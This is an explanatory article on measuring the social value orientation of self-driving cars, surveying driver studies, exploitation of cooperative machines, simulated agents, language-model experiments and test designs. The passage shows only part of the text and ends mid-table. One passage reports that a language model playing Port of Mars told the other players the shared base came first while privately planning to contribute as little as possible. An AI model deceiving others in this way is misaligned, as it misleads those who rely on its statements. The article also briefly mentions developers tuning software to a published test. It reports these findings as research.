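Participants found the responsive car the most relaxing and the least stressful. The non-yielding car was the most stressful, and 20 people called it aggressive. But it made people less hesitant than the yielding car did, because they could tell what it would do. One participant said its firm decision to go made it easy to know they should yield.

The yielding car confused people. Some waited for it while it was supposedly waiting for them, and one described it as "pushy aggressive" because it kept inching forward. Another recalled meeting Waymo vehicles in San Francisco and usually trying to yield to them. Both cars would stop and face each other for up to 30 seconds before the driver gave up and went first. This is only one person's recollection, but it is a real-road example of the standoff between two considerate drivers.

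The experiment is less conclusive about yielding in general. The car never stopped to let the participant through, so the complaints may be more about creeping forward than about giving way. A car that stopped early and clearly might have done better. The results so far cover only what participants said about their experience. Yang and colleagues also recorded how participants drove but left that analysis for a later publication.

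Even so, a single score fits these results poorly, because an average angle can't show whether a vehicle gave way at the right times. Drivers preferred the responsive car to the other two, but its average angle would probably fall between theirs, since it goes in some encounters and waits in others.

### Do people take advantage of considerate vehicles?

A car that yields reliably may also change how other people behave. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to make this argument about pedestrians at crosswalks in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians normally hesitate to step out because a driver may be distracted or unwilling to stop. If self-driving cars always avoid the risk of hitting someone, pedestrians can step out whenever they like. This would make cities more pleasant to walk in but slow the cars down.

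Suppose a pedestrian gains 5 units by stepping out now instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 if hit. Stepping out is the better choice if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 0.5 percent. A pedestrian who puts that chance at 1 percent for a human driver and 0.1 percent for a self-driving car will wait for the human driver but walk in front of the self-driving car. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar worry, that drivers might gradually learn to bully self-driving cars that always cooperate.

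Experiments with economic games suggest that people do treat cooperative machines less generously than people. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but were less likely to return its cooperation. A 2025 study by Karpus and others found the same pattern in the United States, but people in Japan treated the machines much as they treated other people, so the tendency may depend on culture.

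Nobody could get hurt in these games, so participants weren't taking advantage of a lower risk of injury. They may have felt that taking points from a program harms no one. This reasoning doesn't apply well to traffic, because a self-driving taxi often has passengers who lose time when someone cuts in.

On the road, however, a rival explanation is that drivers may accept smaller gaps because they correctly judge that a self-driving car is less likely to hit them. This lower estimated risk can change their behavior while their angle stays the same.

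The shorter gaps that people accepted in front of Waymo vehicles fit either explanation. A study could separate the two by keeping the risk constant and changing who bears the delay. If drivers cut in less often when they can see passengers in the self-driving car, indifference to empty machines is part of the reason. If passengers make no difference, the judgement about safety becomes a more likely explanation, although some drivers may not care about passengers either.

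Automation can also change how people treat each other. In 2023, Hirokazu Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment in which 150 pairs of people remotely drove small robotic vehicles in a coordination game. Automatic braking made participants more willing to give way. Automatic steering stopped reciprocity from developing between them, and the effect persisted after the researchers switched the steering off. Both systems help prevent collisions, but automatic steering may have taken over decisions that people would otherwise have had to negotiate.

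A vehicle's behaviour has effects beyond a single encounter, which matters for any attempt to score it. A policy with a high angle may benefit the driver in front of it today but, over time, encourage drivers on its route to push in. Measuring this change would require recordings of the same roads over months.

### Looking for the best angle in simulation

If neither extreme works well, the best angle may be somewhere between them. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) used simulations to look for the best angle for a group of automated cars that a merging vehicle has to join. The cars learned to drive by trial and error over 15,000 episodes, and their reward combined their own performance with that of others according to the usual formula.

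The study also divided concern for others into what it calls cooperation (towards other automated cars) and sympathy (towards human drivers). A second angle sets the balance between them. The distinction is useful because automated cars with the same policy can be relied on to reciprocate, while human drivers may not.

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), Valiente, Toghi and colleagues extended the simulations to cars leaving a highway, with four automated cars among 18 human-driven ones. They state that the best angle lies somewhere between 0 and 90 degrees, not at either end. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), also by Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, concludes that coordination matters more when the surrounding human drivers are more aggressive.

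The merging simulations also required cars to take different roles, because the researchers designed them so that no automated car could make room alone. One might have to slow down and hold back the human drivers behind it while the automated cars ahead sped up to open a gap. All the automated cars had the same angle, so they acted differently because of their positions on the road.

These older studies provide little evidence about exploitation. The simulated human drivers followed standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. They reacted to the cars around them but couldn't learn from experience that a particular kind of car always gives way.

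Human reactions are central to *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, a 2026 study of highway sections where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are close together. Cars continuing along the highway in the outer lane can stay there, among the cars entering and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Human drivers choose whichever lane is faster for them, while altruistic automated cars account for the effect on everyone's delay.

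In this model, a few altruistic cars can make no difference. Suppose human drivers settle into a pattern where 60 percent of cars stay in the outer lane, because both choices then take equally long. Suppose also that total delay would be lowest if only 40 percent stayed. If 20 percent of the cars are automated and all of them move over, the outer lane becomes faster. Human drivers who would have moved over now stay, until 60 percent of all cars are in the outer lane again. The delay starts to fall only when more than 40 percent of cars are automated, because there are then too few human drivers to bring the outer lane back to 60 percent.

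The study's numerical example has even higher thresholds. With one type of automated car and one type of human driver, the delay fell as the share of automated cars rose from about 65 to 70 percent. With several types of each, the improvement began near 75 percent and levelled off near 80. When the researchers gave the automated cars four different angles between 36 and 90 degrees, the delay fell in steps, with long stretches where adding automated cars did not change it.

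Partly altruistic cars reduced the delay less than fully altruistic ones, whereas the earlier studies found that the best angle lies between the extremes. These findings may not conflict, because the studies define the angle differently. In the simulations from 2021 and 2022, a car at 90 degrees ignores its own reward and optimizes only for other vehicles. In the 2026 model, it minimizes the total delay of all traffic, including its own. If the rewards are on the same scale, a car that optimizes for the total has an angle of 45 degrees in the older formula and 90 degrees in the newer one.

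## What does the angle describe when developers set the objective?

A person's slider angle describes how that person chooses to divide money with a stranger. A self-driving vehicle has no money or time of its own at stake, so an analyst must decide whose reward to count as the vehicle's. The fitted angle can still describe how a driving policy behaves. It may also reflect a choice by the developer, the operator or the passenger, but an analyst can't tell whose choice it was from trajectories alone.

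### Who is the "self"?

Suppose a robotaxi slows down to let a waiting driver turn left, and that driver gains 4 units. The size of the loss from slowing down depends on whose loss the analyst counts. The table gives five possibilities, with invented numbers.

| Reward to self | Effect of slowing down | Net loss | Implied angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's time | The passenger arrives later | 3 | above 36.9° |
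| Passenger's time, but the taxi is empty | Nobody arrives later | 0 | above 0° |
| Operator's running costs | The taxi starts its next trip later | 1 | above 14.0° |
| Operator's running costs and liability | Costs rise by 1, but expected crash claims fall by 2 | −1 | above −14.0° |
| A term in the software | A penalty for driving below the target speed | 6 | above 56.3° |

The car moves the same way in every row. An analyst who counts the operator's costs and liability learns very little, because even a purely selfish company would want the car to slow down. An analyst who uses the software's penalty would conclude that the policy gives the other driver more weight than it gives itself. The rows describe the interests of different parties, so the problem is more than getting the scale of a known reward wrong.

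The passenger's time is the natural measure of the car's own interest when comparing it with human drivers, who bear their own delays. But if the software drives the same way with or without a passenger, the same manoeuvre looks less generous when the car is empty.

Counting the operator's costs causes a different problem when two of its taxis meet. The company bears one taxi's loss and receives the other's gain, so there is no second party. A company seeking only to cut its own costs would make one taxi give way to the other whenever this saved time overall, so its cars would look prosocial towards each other.

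Of these quantities, only the penalty in the software directly affects how the car moves. But outsiders usually can't see it, and the developers may have chosen its size to make the ride smooth rather than to represent anyone's loss.

Laboratory researchers face the same question when a machine replaces a player in an economic game. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a review of more than 160 experiments on how people cooperate with machines. In some, a "token player" collected the machine's earnings. In others, the researchers told participants that nobody would receive the money, or didn't say whether anyone would. Keeping money from the machine leaves another person with less only in the first case, so a participant with the same SVO could treat the machine differently in each.

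Another approach is to drop the idea of a self and ask whose reasons the vehicle should respond to. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The specialists watched a video of an automated vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger had to be on time for an important meeting. The opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it.

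The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, which the researchers linked to the people involved. The specialists consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the traffic rule. The passenger's meeting fits on the axis for reward to self, and the cyclist's safety fits on the axis for reward to other. The double yellow line doesn't clearly belong on either, although it may determine whether the car overtakes.

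### Where a weight on others could exist

Developers can write a policy's objective by hand, train the policy to imitate human drivers, let it learn by trial and error from a reward they design, or combine these methods. The method determines where the weight on other people's outcomes appears, if there is one.

A hand-written objective is the easiest to inspect. The planner compares possible paths by adding up weighted costs and rewards. In Schwarting and colleagues' planner, one weight is the sine of the vehicle's own angle, so anyone with access to the software could look up the angle. They suggest that a user could enter it. Since they learn the rewards from human driving, the designer controls only the balance between the vehicle's own reward and the rewards of others.

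Many planners could work without a term for another person's reward. For example, a planner's weights might apply only to penalties for delay, hard braking and getting too close to objects.

Fixed rules can also matter more than the weights. A planner with an angle of 0 degrees and a rule to stop for anyone on a crossing will stop there as reliably as one with an angle of 90 degrees. The weights in the code are therefore not enough to predict how the car will behave.

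With imitation, developers don't have to specify a reward for anyone. They train a neural network on recordings of human drivers until its movements match theirs as closely as possible. If the recorded drivers made room for others, the network will tend to do so too, but it may have learned only that cars slow down when another car is waiting with its indicator on.

An angle fitted to recordings of several drivers can match none of them. Suppose half of the recorded drivers had an angle of 20 degrees and half had an angle of 60. In one type of encounter, slowing down lowers the driver's own reward by 3 units and raises the other driver's by 4. In another, it lowers the driver's own reward by 4 and raises the other driver's by 3. Drivers slow down in the first type if their angle is above 36.9 degrees and in the second if it is above 53.1, so the 60-degree drivers slow down in both and the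 20-degree drivers in neither.

A network that reproduces these proportions slows down half the time in each type of encounter. The maximum-entropy model then fits an angle of 45 degrees, which none of the recorded drivers had. The fitted angle also depends on how the car uses the network. If slightly more than half of the drivers had an angle of 20 degrees and the car always chose the most common action, it would never slow down in either type of encounter, and its fitted angle would be below 36.9 degrees.

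In reinforcement learning, the software tries different actions, usually in simulation, and learns which ones earn the most reward. If the developers include other drivers' outcomes in that reward, the training code contains a weight on those outcomes. The finished network doesn't have to store that weight as a separate number, so an inspector would have to look for it in the company's training code. If the reward covers only progress and collisions, there is no weight on others, but the network may still learn to give way because doing so prevents crashes.

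### Learning agents with an assigned angle

An early study tested whether agents trained with a particular angle behave accordingly. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated agents a target angle and trained them in groups of five to play two computer games. Each agent learned to maximise

own reward − *w* × |target angle − observed angle|,

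where the observed angle is the arctangent of the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own, and *w* determines how much the target matters.

Unlike in the usual formula, the angle here is a desired division of rewards. Suppose an agent with a target of 45 degrees earns 10 points. It receives no penalty if the others also average 10. If they average 5, the observed angle is 26.6 degrees, and if they average 20, it is 63.4 degrees. The agent is penalised in both cases, so training pushes it towards equal rewards rather than the largest total.

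An agent with a target of 0 degrees is also affected by what the others earn. Whenever they earn points, the observed angle rises above the target and the agent's penalty grows. McKee and colleagues call such agents individualistic, but under the usual formula they would be slightly competitive.

In one game, HarvestPatch, players collect apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so anyone who takes the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone. In the other, Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. The table shows the results for groups whose members all had the same target. Equality runs from 0, where one player gets everything, to 1, where all earn the same.

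| Target angle | HarvestPatch, total reward | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 |
| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 |

Raising the target angle from 0 to 45 degrees made little difference to the total reward. Raising it to 90 degrees increased the total a great deal, but a few agents collected most of it. At 90 degrees, every agent aims for the others to have all the reward, but some agents still have to collect it, so most worked for the group while a few specialised in eating the apples.

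McKee and colleagues gave all of these agents the same target, but an observer who fitted angles to them would find many altruists and a few egoists. The difference came from the roles the agents settled into during training. A fleet of identical cars could produce a similar mixture if some mostly made room and others mostly moved into it.

McKee and colleagues then examined two successful groups in which the targets varied around an average of 75 degrees. Agents with higher targets had higher observed angles, left more of the last apples uneaten and cleaned more of the river. The assigned angles therefore helped to predict which agents would be more prosocial, although agents generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets.

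*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also uses SVO to mean a motivation that transforms an agent's reward. Psychologists measure SVO, whereas researchers in this line of work set it themselves and must then measure the agent's behaviour separately to find out whether the setting had the intended effect.

### Language models with an assigned angle

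Developers can give a language model an angle in a sentence of text, without further training. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. Five copies played Port of Mars, a game in which settlers on Mars can spend their time maintaining a shared base or collecting points for themselves. If the base fails, everyone loses. Each copy's instructions explained SVO and assigned that copy an angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees.

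The behaviour broadly followed the instructions. The player at −15 degrees spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the base and finished with about 10 points, compared with 7 blocks and 4 points for the player at 60 degrees. It also used 60 percent of its opportunities to gain points by damaging the base, while the player at 60 degrees used 20 percent. The players in between showed no clear linear trend on that measure.

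The players' messages to each other were less reliable. In games where the player at −15 degrees was the leader, it told the others that the health of the base came first but privately planned to contribute as little as possible. Groups with low-angle leaders survived more often than groups with high-angle ones. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders may have encouraged the others to contribute more, so the messages seem to have helped the group even though they misrepresented the leader.

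All five players were the same model, so the differences between them came from their instructions. An angle fitted to each player would have reflected those instructions and how well the model followed them, but not any orientation of the model's own.

### Language models that answer the slider items

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) both measured angles and assigned them. They gave the six slider items to eight language models, including four of OpenAI's GPT models. The models also played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game.

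The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every turn. The player who ends the game takes three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. Ending the game on the first turn gives the players 30 and 10 points, while waiting until the sixth gives them 180 and 60. If neither player ends the game, both receive nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Cooperation means passing up the larger share in the hope that the other player will also keep the game going.

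The models' slider angles did not predict how they played, and the angles varied with how the task was presented. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when asked for its own choice and prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice. Listing the same nine splits in reverse order lowered the average angle across the models but raised GPT-5.4's.

The order effect is the stronger evidence against a stable orientation, because reversing a list doesn't change what any of the options are worth. The lack of a link between the angle and how the models played is less conclusive. Even in people, the slider angle correlates only weakly with cooperation in a single game, and a correlation that weak would be almost impossible to detect among eight models. Saponara and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the answers might have been more consistent with it on.

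Assigning an angle worked better. The researchers gave the models real participants' slider answers and the resulting angle and category, and told them to act accordingly. Higher angles generally made the models less likely to end the game. When the researchers weighted the results by how common each set of answers was among people, the average difference from human play fell by 25 percent in the version of the game that could end with nothing and by 36 percent in the version that could end with equal shares.

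Even so, in the version that could end with nothing, flipping a coin at each turn matched human play better than six of the eight models did. The improvement is also less surprising because the models were instructed to act in line with the angle. It shows that they can turn a description of a prosocial person into prosocial moves, which is useful for simulating people but doesn't require the models to have a preference of their own.

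A model's apparent orientation can also change with its role. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) classified the written reasoning of language models in games about a shared resource. The reasoning was more prosocial when a model played a worker or peasant than when it played the boss or king. For o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, 83 and 78 percent of the reasoning was prosocial in two versions of the game. In another version, which added the power to misrepresent information, 86 percent was individualistic. Drivers on Highway 101 also had different fitted angles depending on whether they were merging, but in the games researchers can be sure that the same language model produced both results.

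### Driving profiles and assertive robotaxis

Some drivers can already choose how their car behaves from a menu. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that a person must monitor, offers several driving profiles. In October 2025 Tesla added Sloth, which drives more slowly and chooses lanes more conservatively than the existing Chill profile, and Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the Hurry profile.

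Two identical cars with the same software version can therefore behave differently at the same merge, and a roadside observer can't see which profile is on. The profiles are not SVO settings, though. A faster profile might place more value on the occupants' time while treating other drivers' rewards as before. An analyst who didn't know this would estimate too low an angle, as with the driver rushing to a hospital.

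Robotaxi passengers usually have less control, and the company decides how assertive the cars should be. Bindley (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars in San Francisco had become noticeably less polite. A Waymo used to wait if it reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, but one had now set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of taking its turn. A man said that another had started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it on a crosswalk.

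Waymo confirmed that it had made a change. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". For example, the cars had learned to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. He said the cars needed to be assertive for the service to expand in San Francisco, and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic.

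This is good evidence that Waymo chose the change, but the incidents are anecdotes. The article gives no measurements of how often the cars gave way before and after the change. The new behaviour would probably lower the cars' fitted angles, because they now go first in situations where they used to wait.

A lower angle would not necessarily mean that Waymo had decided to care less about other people. Suppose a taxi slows down for a waiting driver, and that driver gains 4 units, the passenger loses 3 and two drivers behind the taxi lose 2 each. Under a policy that gives equal weight to the passenger and the waiting driver, the taxi slows down, because the two of them gain 1 unit overall. Under a policy that gives equal weight to all four people, the taxi carries on, because together they would lose 3 if it slowed down. An analyst who looked only at the taxi and the waiting car would give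 the second policy the lower angle, although it takes more people into account.

Ludwick's explanation fits that example, but so does a simpler commercial motive, since faster trips let each taxi carry more passengers. The two motives would produce similar trajectories on a busy street. The trajectories might differ on an empty street, where waiting would hold up no one behind the taxi and only the commercial reason not to wait would remain.

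Engineers who aim for "socially compliant" driving don't necessarily aim for a high angle either. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define it as driving predictably and in line with what other road users expect, including local customs. A car could meet this definition with quite a low angle in a city where drivers expect others to push in, though the same behaviour might count as rude elsewhere.

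### People who program a vehicle in advance

If owners could program their own cars, the cars might reflect the owners' SVO. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch tested how people make such choices in five experiments with 1,225 participants in total. Participants had to decide whether to use the car's air conditioning, which made them more comfortable but harmed the environment, rather than whether to give way.

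The first experiment involved 96 Americans, as Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports. Each played ten rounds of a version of the prisoner's dilemma with three other people. Half decided on the spot what to do when the car stopped, and half programmed the decision beforehand. Those who programmed their cars were more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of where they stood on a scale from selfish to selfless.

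The later experiments in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* tested why the effect occurs and how far it extends. According to Carne, the second showed that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less prominent in people's minds. In the third, participants still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car during the game. In the fourth, they adjusted their programs in response to how others behaved. The same effect appeared in the fifth, which used an abstract game without cars.

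These results make it hard to infer an owner's SVO from how their car behaves. The same person would probably program a car in advance to behave more cooperatively than they would when driving it themselves. If an analyst fitted one angle to the programmed car and another to the person's own driving, the difference could reflect when the person made the decision rather than how much they cared about others.

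The experiments may also make programmed cars look more considerate than they would be in traffic. Leaving the air conditioning off is slightly uncomfortable, while giving way delays the owner for the benefit of a stranger they may never see. An owner choosing a driving profile for the morning commute might be very aware of that delay. De Melo and colleagues also note that governments, manufacturers and owners may share such decisions and have competing interests.

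### A summary, a disposition or a choice

A fitted angle for a self-driving vehicle could be a convenient summary of how the vehicle behaved, a real disposition of its driving policy, or evidence of a choice that somebody made. An analyst can accept more than one of these interpretations, but each needs different evidence.

Trajectories most directly support reading the angle as a summary of behavior, because that reading makes no claim about preferences. It resembles the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 to describe consumers by their choices, without assuming anything about the satisfaction those choices bring. The theory requires choices to be consistent, so someone who picks apples when pears are available at the same price shouldn't pick pears the next time the same options come up.

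A car's decisions may not fit any single angle. Suppose a car gives way when it would lose 4 units and the other driver would gain 3, but refuses when it would lose 3 and the other driver would gain 4. The first decision implies an angle above 53.1 degrees and the second an angle below 36.9. No angle satisfies both, though a fitting algorithm would still return one, perhaps 45 degrees. Such decisions could easily arise if the car follows a rule about the type of junction and ignores what anyone gains or loses.

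The angle can summarise behaviour consistently and still be a poor guide to motives. Amartya Sen made this point about revealed preference in 1973, using the prisoner's dilemma. Two selfish prisoners would both be better off under a code of conduct that made each act as if he cared about the other. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they did care. Similarly, a company might program its cars to open gaps because blocked junctions delay its own fleet. The angle would describe the cars' behaviour correctly, but calling it SVO would wrongly suggest that the gaps were opened out of concern for other drivers.

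Why the car gives way makes no difference to the driver waiting to turn until conditions change. The company might remove the rule if its cars stopped getting stuck at that junction. Saying that the policy has a real disposition makes a claim about how it would behave in such cases, including encounters that haven't happened yet. A policy could be disposed to give way on roads where it has never driven, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

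A system can have a disposition of this kind without feelings, or even a weight in its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. The description helped to predict the program's moves, although nothing in its code corresponded to that thought. Dennett considers it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to a machine if doing so reliably predicts what it does. A network trained by imitation could therefore have a prosocial disposition without containing a number that represents it.

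The most important prediction is that a policy that gives weight to others should give way more often when the waiting driver has more to gain, just as the considerate driver, unlike the nervous one, slowed down more. Developers can test this by running the same software through the same simulated encounter thousands of times and changing only the other driver's stakes. Psychologists can't do this with people, because people remember the previous trial.

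The experiments with artificial agents show that such a disposition is possible but not guaranteed. In the groups with varied targets, the agents trained by McKee and colleagues behaved more prosocially in several ways when their target was higher, as a disposition would predict. But agents with identical targets of 90 degrees split into givers and takers. The language models' slider angles changed with the order of the options, which suggests that the models had no stable disposition for the test to measure.

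Tesla's profiles and Waymo's assertiveness are consistent with reading the angle as evidence of a choice, but a trajectory doesn't show who made that choice. A low angle could come from the developer's default, the operator's setting for a busy city or a passenger in a hurry. Training a network mostly on impatient drivers might also produce a low angle that nobody at the company intended. An investigator would need the training reward, the settings or the company's statements to distinguish these causes.

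In the machine learning paper *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This definition helps clarify where the goal lies. If a new sign at a junction required waiting drivers to stay put, slowing down for them would no longer help anyone. A planner that calculates the other driver's reward at every moment would stop slowing down there, but a network that had only learned to slow down for waiting cars might continue until the company noticed the delays and retrained it.

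In the second case, the goal belongs more to the company and its training process than to the software in the car. The company is also the one that can correct an angle nobody intended. If it measures how its cars treat other drivers and then releases the software unchanged, the angle is partly its choice, even if the behaviour first arose by accident from the training data.

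## How could a deployed vehicle's cooperativeness be measured better?

A tester who chooses the encounters can learn more about a driving policy than an observer who records ordinary traffic. The tester could run the actual software on a test track or in a simulator, change how much the other driver stands to gain, and check whether the vehicle responds. Simpler measures, such as how often a vehicle yields, need fewer assumptions about rewards but reveal less about why it yielded. New official rules for self-driving vehicles allow both kinds of evidence, though they set no numerical standard for how considerate a vehicle must be.

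### Varying what the other driver gains

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction in one of two oncoming lanes while a driver waits to turn left across both. Slowing down to let that driver turn delays the car's passenger by 3 seconds. A group of cars follows just behind in the other lane, so the self-driving car's braking won't delay them. If the self-driving car doesn't yield, the waiting driver has to let the whole group pass too. The tester can therefore change how much time yielding saves the waiting driver by making the group longer or shorter.

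If a second is worth the same to both people, the time one loses by yielding divided by the time the other saves is the tangent of the social value orientation angle at which yielding becomes worthwhile.

| Time the waiting driver saves | Cost / benefit | Yielding implies an angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.3 | above 16.7° |
| 4 s | 0.75 | above 36.9° |
| 2 s | 1.5 | above 56.3° |

A vehicle that yields to save the other driver 10 or 4 seconds, but not 2, has an angle between 36.9 and 56.3 degrees. Testing more ratios would narrow the range, as the six slider items do for a person. For example, testing a saving of 3 seconds would split the range at 45 degrees.

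Software may react differently to nearly identical scenes, so the tester would repeat each encounter. Suppose the vehicle yields in 90 percent of runs when the other driver saves 10 seconds, 70 percent at 4 seconds and 20 percent at 2. A straight line between the last two results puts the 50 percent point at a ratio of about 1.05, or an angle of 46 degrees.

The test would also show if a vehicle's choices fit no angle, for example if it yields to save someone 2 seconds but not 10.

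These figures are only an illustration, and the tester must still set the rewards. If the passenger dislikes the braking as much as losing another 3 seconds, yielding is equivalent to losing 6 seconds, and the thresholds become 31.0, 56.3 and 71.6 degrees. The vehicle that yielded to save another driver 10 and 4 seconds but not 2 would then have an angle between 56.3 and 71.6 degrees. The tester could avoid choosing between the two answers by publishing the result in seconds, stating that the vehicle gives up 3 seconds of its passenger's time to save another driver 4 seconds, but not to save them 2. Readers could then decide for themselves how much weight to give the braking.

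The vehicle's sensors must also be able to detect what is at stake. If a truck hides the approaching group, a policy that ignores the group's length may lack the information. A short planning horizon could also hide the difference.

A simulator allows many more runs than a test track, but a track includes real sensors, brakes and tyres. Making the other driver realistic is harder. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that simulated traffic often replays recorded trajectories, which can't react to the vehicle under test. Simulated drivers that do react often follow simple models that misrepresent how people drive. A scripted driver is probably good enough for the left turn, since that driver only has to wait for a gap. At a merge, where both drivers keep adjusting to each other, a person should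 control the other car.

Developers might also tune their software to a published test. A tester could make this harder by choosing the speeds, junctions and group lengths at random and keeping the exact runs secret until the test is over.

### Separating consideration from caution

A self-driving car might yield to save a waiting driver time, or because it predicts that the driver will pull out. A tester can distinguish these explanations by varying the time saved and the risk of the driver pulling out independently. In the invented results below, the waiting car either stands still or creeps forward.

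| Waiting car | Yields when the other driver saves 2 s | Yields when the other driver saves 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 20% | 60% |
| Creeps forward | 50% | 90% |

The larger benefit raises yielding by 40 percentage points when risk is equal, which caution alone would not explain. The creeping raises yielding by 30 points when benefit is equal, which suggests caution.

However, changing the benefit to the other driver may also change the risk. A driver who faces a long wait might be more tempted to pull out, and a policy trained on human driving could have learned this. It would then yield more often to drivers with more to gain, but only to avoid a collision. If the software calculates the probability that the waiting car will pull out, the developer could disclose it, and the tester could compare only runs in which that probability was the same.

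Two further controls are fairly easy to add. The tester can park an empty trailer where the waiting car stood, to measure how much the self-driving car slows for any large object near its path. The tester can also put two cars close behind the self-driving car. A policy that takes everyone's time into account should yield less often in this case, because yielding delays three cars instead of one.

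The vehicle's results would be more informative if compared with those of human drivers in the same encounters. An error in the weight given to braking wouldn't change which ranked as more cooperative if the error was the same for both. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences, since people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Using the same encounters removes the differences in conditions, and the tester can select drivers by experience.

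People in a simulator don't actually lose 3 seconds of their day, so the tester could pay them and deduct money for each second of delay. Using the same rate for the waiting participant would put both people's losses in the same unit, as points do in the Slider Measure. The participants could also take the Slider Measure. With enough participants, the study would provide the missing comparison between slider angles and driving.

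### Measures that need no theory of preferences

Analysts can also describe a vehicle's conduct without inferring what it values. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters in which the vehicle yields | Who goes first | What yielding cost and whether it helped anyone |
| Delay imposed on others | Time lost by everyone affected, including drivers behind | Fear, discomfort and risk |
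| Gaps the vehicle accepts | How little room it leaves when it turns or merges | Whether the next driver had to brake |
| Post-encroachment time | How narrowly two road users missed each other | Why the margin was large or small |
| Ratings by other road users | Whether people felt safe and understood the vehicle | Effects on people who didn't notice it |

The yield share is the easiest measure to count but also the easiest to misread, because a vehicle can reach 100 percent by stopping for everyone. Measuring the delay it causes would reveal this problem. If a car waits 5 seconds after a pedestrian has cleared its path, with three cars behind it, it delays other people by 15 seconds in total and benefits nobody. But delay has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can rerun the same scene with a different driver in a simulator, while a roadside observer has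 to estimate the alternative.

A related measure is how much a vehicle disturbs the traffic behind it. In the recordings from Washington, D.C., Elayan and Kontar compared how strongly a vehicle accelerated and braked over 10 seconds with how strongly the driver behind it did. The following driver damped these changes better behind a human driver than behind an automated vehicle, but the difference was small and the recordings included few automated vehicles.

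Measurements should include the gaps in traffic that a vehicle rejects as well as those it accepts, because accepted gaps alone don't show the smallest gap it would take. A car that turns through a 7-second gap after refusing a 6-second one seems to require between 6 and 7 seconds, but a car that takes a 7-second gap at the first opportunity might have accepted 4. Very cautious vehicles also score well on this measure, although drivers waiting behind them may not find them cooperative.

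*Post-encroachment time* is usually the time between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there. If a truck reaches the crossing point after 8 seconds and clears it after 10, and a car arrives after 13, the post-encroachment time is 3 seconds. Elayan and Kontar instead use the time between the two arrivals, which would be about 5 seconds in this example, and only for road users who came within 5 metres of each other. Scores from studies with different definitions are therefore not interchangeable.

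The usual danger thresholds for such measures come from human driving. Elayan and Kontar note that these thresholds don't allow for the faster reactions of automated vehicles, so a margin that would be alarming with a human driver may be acceptable with an automated vehicle. However, a pedestrian may still find that margin alarming.

A comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers can even reverse depending on whether an analyst counts risky spells or measures how long each one lasts. In the Washington recordings, automated vehicles more often had brief spells less than 3 seconds from a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider. Human drivers had fewer such spells, but theirs tended to last longer.

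Ratings capture things that positions and speeds can't, such as whether a pedestrian understood that the car would stop. Scarì and colleagues describe questionnaires about whether the encounter was free from obstruction and whether the person could keep their preferred speed. But ratings also reflect people's existing opinions about self-driving cars. A tester could partly control for this by not telling participants who or what is driving.

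The most useful simple way to compare driving policies would probably be to report how often a vehicle yields at each level of benefit to the other driver, along with the delay to everyone affected. This would show whether the vehicle gives way when doing so helps, without converting the results into a social value orientation angle.

### Proposals for evaluating social conduct

Researchers have started to propose broader evaluations. Scarì and colleagues sorted possible measures into four domains and tried one from each in a driving simulator, where participants had to merge alongside another car.

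| Domain | Measure in the merging study |
|---|---|
| Effect of the interaction | How safe participants felt |
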